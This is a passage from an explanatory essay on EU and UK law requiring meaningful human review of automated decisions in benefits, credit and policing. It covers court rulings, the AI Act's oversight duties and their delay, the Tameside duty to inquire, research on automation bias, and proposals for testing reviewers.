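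The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the woman might not get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have no duty to share the information it had, and the lender generally did not have it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The ruling concerned private contracts, but the same reasoning could cover a fraud score that one public agency calculates and another acts on.

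The court did not say how strongly a score must influence a decision, and agreement rates alone are not enough to measure that influence, as the Dane County bail trial showed. Suppose a lender refuses 95 of every 100 people with low scores. If it would have refused 90 of those 95 anyway after reading their bank statements, the score changed five decisions, but if it would have refused only 40, the score changed 55. A lender or a benefits office could measure this effect by withholding the score in a random sample of cases, but the ruling does not require it to.

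### Checking passenger matches by hand

In June 2022, the EU's Court of Justice set requirements for human review in a case brought by a Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains. EU law makes airlines send booking data to national units, whose computers compare passengers with police databases and with criteria for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. The court allowed this only under strict conditions, including that staff must individually review every match by non-automated means, using clear, objective criteria provided by their governments. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria, partly because nobody may be able to find out why such a system flagged a passenger.

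According to the judgment, at least five out of six people flagged by the computers in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on individual review, to be false matches. The software performed poorly, but the rejections are encouraging because they show that reviewers weren't approving matches blindly. Frequent errors probably make reviewers more careful, because those who find several every day have a reason to keep looking. The figure doesn't show whether the remaining matches were right, or how many dangerous passengers the computers missed.

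In February 2025 the court ruled on what people can learn about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of which personal data the firm had used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

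Such an explanation could help Maria considerably. If the office told her that the payment would have continued if she had attended, and that nothing else affected the result, she would know the computer had not considered the nurse's letter. But this right applies to automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. If an officer has properly reviewed the case, Maria may have to rely on the ordinary duty to give reasons.

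### What the AI Act asks of vendors and agencies

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates how companies design software and how organisations use it. Its strictest general duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used for public benefits, policing, migration, courts, hiring and credit. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware that they may tend to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

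Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that no earlier EU law seems to have named one. They found little in the Act's drafting history to explain the choice. Singling out one bias could lead providers worried about Article 14 to design software that encourages people to override it too often. If the software is accurate, many of those overrides will replace right answers with wrong ones.

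Article 26 of the Act separately requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The list does not include time, though a court could reasonably treat it as part of support.

This division of duties does not match the causes of the bias. A vendor can put a warning on the screen of Maria's officer, but the benefits office decides whether she has ninety seconds or ten minutes for each file. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore argue that deployers should share the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, although Article 26 does not mention it. They also fear that vendors will treat giving notice as enough. An officer who knows about the bias may still miss the letter in front of her, just as the students whom Skitka had taught about it often obeyed wrong instructions.

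Regulators would find a breach hard to prove. One bad decision does not prove automation bias, because unbiased officers also make mistakes and people often disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system picks four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the target. An overseer might still consider the shortlist fair, and discrimination law does not require her to apply the provider's threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, for example by checking the time stamps on decisions, which would quickly expose the clerk who approves a stoppage every 12 seconds.

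For remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in camera footage, Article 14 requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration and border control, the settings where a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest. The second check may also be less effective than intended. Adding a second person did not significantly reduce errors in Skitka's experiment, and two people comparing the same similar faces can easily make the same mistake.

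The AI Act also leaves out simple programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging would probably have fallen outside it, as would a one-line instruction to stop payments after a missed interview. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude such programs, because it covers automated processing of any kind.

### Oversight duties postponed to 2027 and beyond

Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few weeks before that date. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess benefit claims, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

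The duties will apply to a system already in use only if its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office that installed a risk model in November 2027 and did not change its design could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applied. The GDPR would cover the model throughout, but only if its output amounted to an automated decision.

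The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. Companies can fairly complain if they must meet a requirement as vague as "effective" oversight without knowing how regulators will judge it. But the delay gives the standards bodies time to include tests of how people actually use a system.

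The European Union also relaxed a more general training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff working with AI understood it well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding. The separate requirement for trained overseers of high-risk systems remains.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and requires organisations to consider how much the decision relied on profiling. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For other data, an organisation no longer needs one of the old exceptions to automate a significant decision, but Article 22C requires safeguards. Article 22D lets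 ministers specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

The safeguards have been in force since 5 February 2026, according to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026). The organisation must tell people about such a decision, let them respond to and challenge it, and involve a human if they ask.

In Maria's case, the restriction on sensitive data could make it easier to lawfully automate the decision with a program that ignored the most important fact, which was in the nurse's letter. A program that read the letter would be using health data, so it would need a stronger legal justification than one that looked only at attendance.

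The new articles do not define "meaningful". Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, set out its expectations in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, written for the old Article 22. Reviewers should take an active part instead of routinely applying the system's recommendation, and should have the authority and competence to go against it. They should weigh it against all the available data and consider other relevant factors. This is close to the European guidelines and has the same difficulty with an officer who could do all of this but doesn't.

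If an officer's involvement is meaningful, the safeguards in Article 22C do not apply. That makes sense when the review is good, because Maria has already had the human attention that Article 22C would let her ask for. But she can't easily tell whether the officer's involvement was meaningful, and the office has an incentive to call every review meaningful.

### The Tameside duty to inquire

Huq argues that an older rule can help people when software only advises. The rule requires an official to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council in Tameside, near Manchester, to go ahead with a plan to abolish its grammar schools. The newly elected council wanted to keep them, which meant selecting pupils before the start of term. The minister thought this unworkable because teachers were threatening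 not to cooperate. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him because he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers' help.

In Maria's case, this duty ordinarily covers the facts of her absence, including the nurse's letter. Huq would extend it to the software, so that an office that relies heavily on a recommendation should also have made reasonable inquiries into whether the program suits the task and how reliable it is. For example, the office might ask whether anyone had tested the program on people who missed interviews because they were in hospital. How much it must ask would depend on the statute and on how far officers rely on the program.

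The law firm Browne Jacobson says local councils may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where the key data came from or how good they were. According to Pinsent Masons, officials fetter their discretion if a statute lets them choose among several outcomes but they only accept or reject an algorithm's recommendation. Maria's office could do this while still allowing overrides, if her officer had the power to delay or reduce a stoppage but the officer's screen offered only "approve" and "reject".

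The main weakness of the *Tameside* duty is that courts enforce it lightly. In a 2014 case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court said that it is mainly up to the authority to decide how much to inquire. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. An office that had tested its program on a few hundred old files would probably pass, even if a statistician would have wanted thousands. Huq notes that the legal scholar Paul Craig has suggested stricter review where AI contributes significantly to a decision or threatens fundamental rights, but thinks the existing standard can adapt, because the more officials rely on a system, the more central information about that system becomes to a rational decision. The Court of Appeal has also said that relevant information matters more when an official has wider discretion.

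Someone still has to bring the case, and Maria may not know that there was a program to challenge. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has begun a project on automated decisions in the public sector. Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' briefings, reports that the Commission doubts whether judicial review suits such decisions and called the lack of a coherent framework arguably "the most significant current challenge in public law". *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, described the law as "patchy and confused" and warned that some people harmed by AI would have no redress.

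### An experiment with hiring and lending professionals

These laws all rest on the assumption that a person who reviews the software's output will protect the people it affects. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on discrimination in which the European Commission's research centre tested this assumption.

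The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose between pairs of these people as job applicants or borrowers. They saw each person's sex, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the person they chose had performed well. Some chose unaided, while others saw grades from a "fair" program, which ignored sex and nationality, or from a "generic" one, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned those who saw the generic grades that relying on them could lead them to discriminate.

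The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory program as the fair one. Without software, they favoured women. The fair program removed that preference, while the discriminatory one led them to favour men and discriminate against Italians. The warning and a breakdown of how each characteristic had affected the grade did not prevent this.

But the professionals often overrode the software. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the software. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call the result algorithm aversion, not automation bias. An agency that saw so many overrides might conclude that its staff were exercising independent judgement, even though the software was still biasing their choices against women.

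Oversight probably diluted the generic program's bias, since the professionals so often ignored a system that strongly favoured men. It would have diluted the fair program's benefits in the same way, because they seem to have overridden both programs without much regard to which was fair. The experiment used small payments and brief profiles, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a real bank. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, however, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted better guidance on when to override, which a law does not provide just by giving them the power to do so.

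### Green's objection and the moral crumple zone

The American researcher Ben Green raised a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and found three main approaches. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that a person be able to override the software, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded from research on human judgement that people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them.

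He also argued that the policies make matters worse by legitimising software that governments should not use. If an official is there to catch mistakes, an agency can adopt a tool that nobody would trust to decide alone. Some American decisions fit this pattern. The Wisconsin court accepted a secret risk score partly because a judge remained free to disagree with it, and the Department of Homeland Security has argued that many of its tools are not high-impact because they only support decisions.

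Green also worries that oversight shifts blame from the people who chose and built the system to the person supervising it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argued, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even with little control over what happened, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that the valve was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

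Maria's officer could easily end up in this position. If she approves a wrongful stoppage after ninety seconds with a screen that hides the letter, her name is on the decision, and the office can discipline her for carelessness without mentioning the screen or the workload. But whether an overseer takes the blame depends a good deal on who investigates and how far back they look. After the Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado, American investigators cleared them of negligence, and the British inquiry examined their training and the computer's settings.

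Green's claim about what people can do is also too sweeping, because people catch some kinds of error under some conditions. Reviewers of passenger data reject most of the matches they receive. In Michigan, fraud findings that staff had worked on held up better than those the computer had made alone, although the cases may have differed. Green's complaint about false reassurance is harder to answer, because most of the laws let an agency rely on its reviewers without measuring what they catch.

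### Better conditions for reviewers

One reply to Green is to improve the conditions of review. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes two qualities that people often confuse in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Oversight is meaningful if the person is actively involved and in a position to improve decisions, and effective if outcomes actually get better, so an office's oversight could be meaningful without being effective.

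The EDPS recommends software that displays a confidence level, gives a clear rationale, and passes unusual cases, such as a claimant whose records conflict, to a person. The screen should prompt officials to think critically, and they need enough time to react. The EDPS also warns that an official may have formal authority to overrule the software but be afraid to use it in case the software turns out to be right. Some of this advice is better supported than the rest, since experiments suggest that explanations often fail to improve decisions, whereas designs that make people think first have reduced errors.

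This and the European and British guidance together suggest four conditions for meaningful human review. Maria's office could check each one without asking its officers whether they feel in control.

| Condition | What the office could check |
|---|---|
| Authority | Whether officers who override the program face reprimands or extra paperwork |
| Information | Whether the nurse's letter and the reasons for the recommendation appear on the officer's screen |
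| Competence | Whether officers can still decide a sample of files correctly without the program |
| Time | How long officers spend on each file, compared with how long it takes to read one |

The EDPS also proposes a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on recommendations. The agency would design its safeguards as if the system were deciding alone. This is advice, not a legal interpretation, but a legislature could make it a rule. An agency would then have to show that its officers really decide in order to avoid the duties attached to automated decisions. At present, the burden of proof would fall on Maria, even though the office holds all the records.

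### Proof before deployment

Green would go further by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review that case, and the agency could not adopt the system without democratic approval.

The agency could test oversight by planting known errors among ordinary files, as psychologists do, and intercepting the results before they reach a claimant. Suppose a program is wrong in 4% of cases, so 2,500 files contain 100 errors. If officers catch 50 of these but wrongly change 24 of the 2,400 correct answers, they reduce the total to 74 errors. If they catch only 20 and make the same 24 wrong changes, the total rises to 104, which is more than the program would have made without review.

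Officers could easily produce the first result in a convenient trial and the second in their daily work. Officers who know they are being tested will read more carefully, and they will stay more alert when a third of the files contain errors than when 4% do. The test would therefore need a realistic workload and error rate, which means thousands of files. Planted errors also have to be clear mistakes, such as a stoppage that ignores a hospital letter, so the test is less useful for studying cases where reasonable officers disagree.

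Agencies could object that nobody demands such proof from officials who work without software. That is a good reason to test those officials on the same files, since a flawed program with mediocre reviewers may still be better than what the office had before. Green's proposal could also delay useful tools, but an office without 2,500 old files to test probably has too few cases to need automation.

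If the reviewers failed the test, the agency could still ask the legislature to let the program decide alone. The agency would then have to defend the program's own error rate and pay for a proper appeals system, and it could no longer cite an officer's signature as the safeguard.
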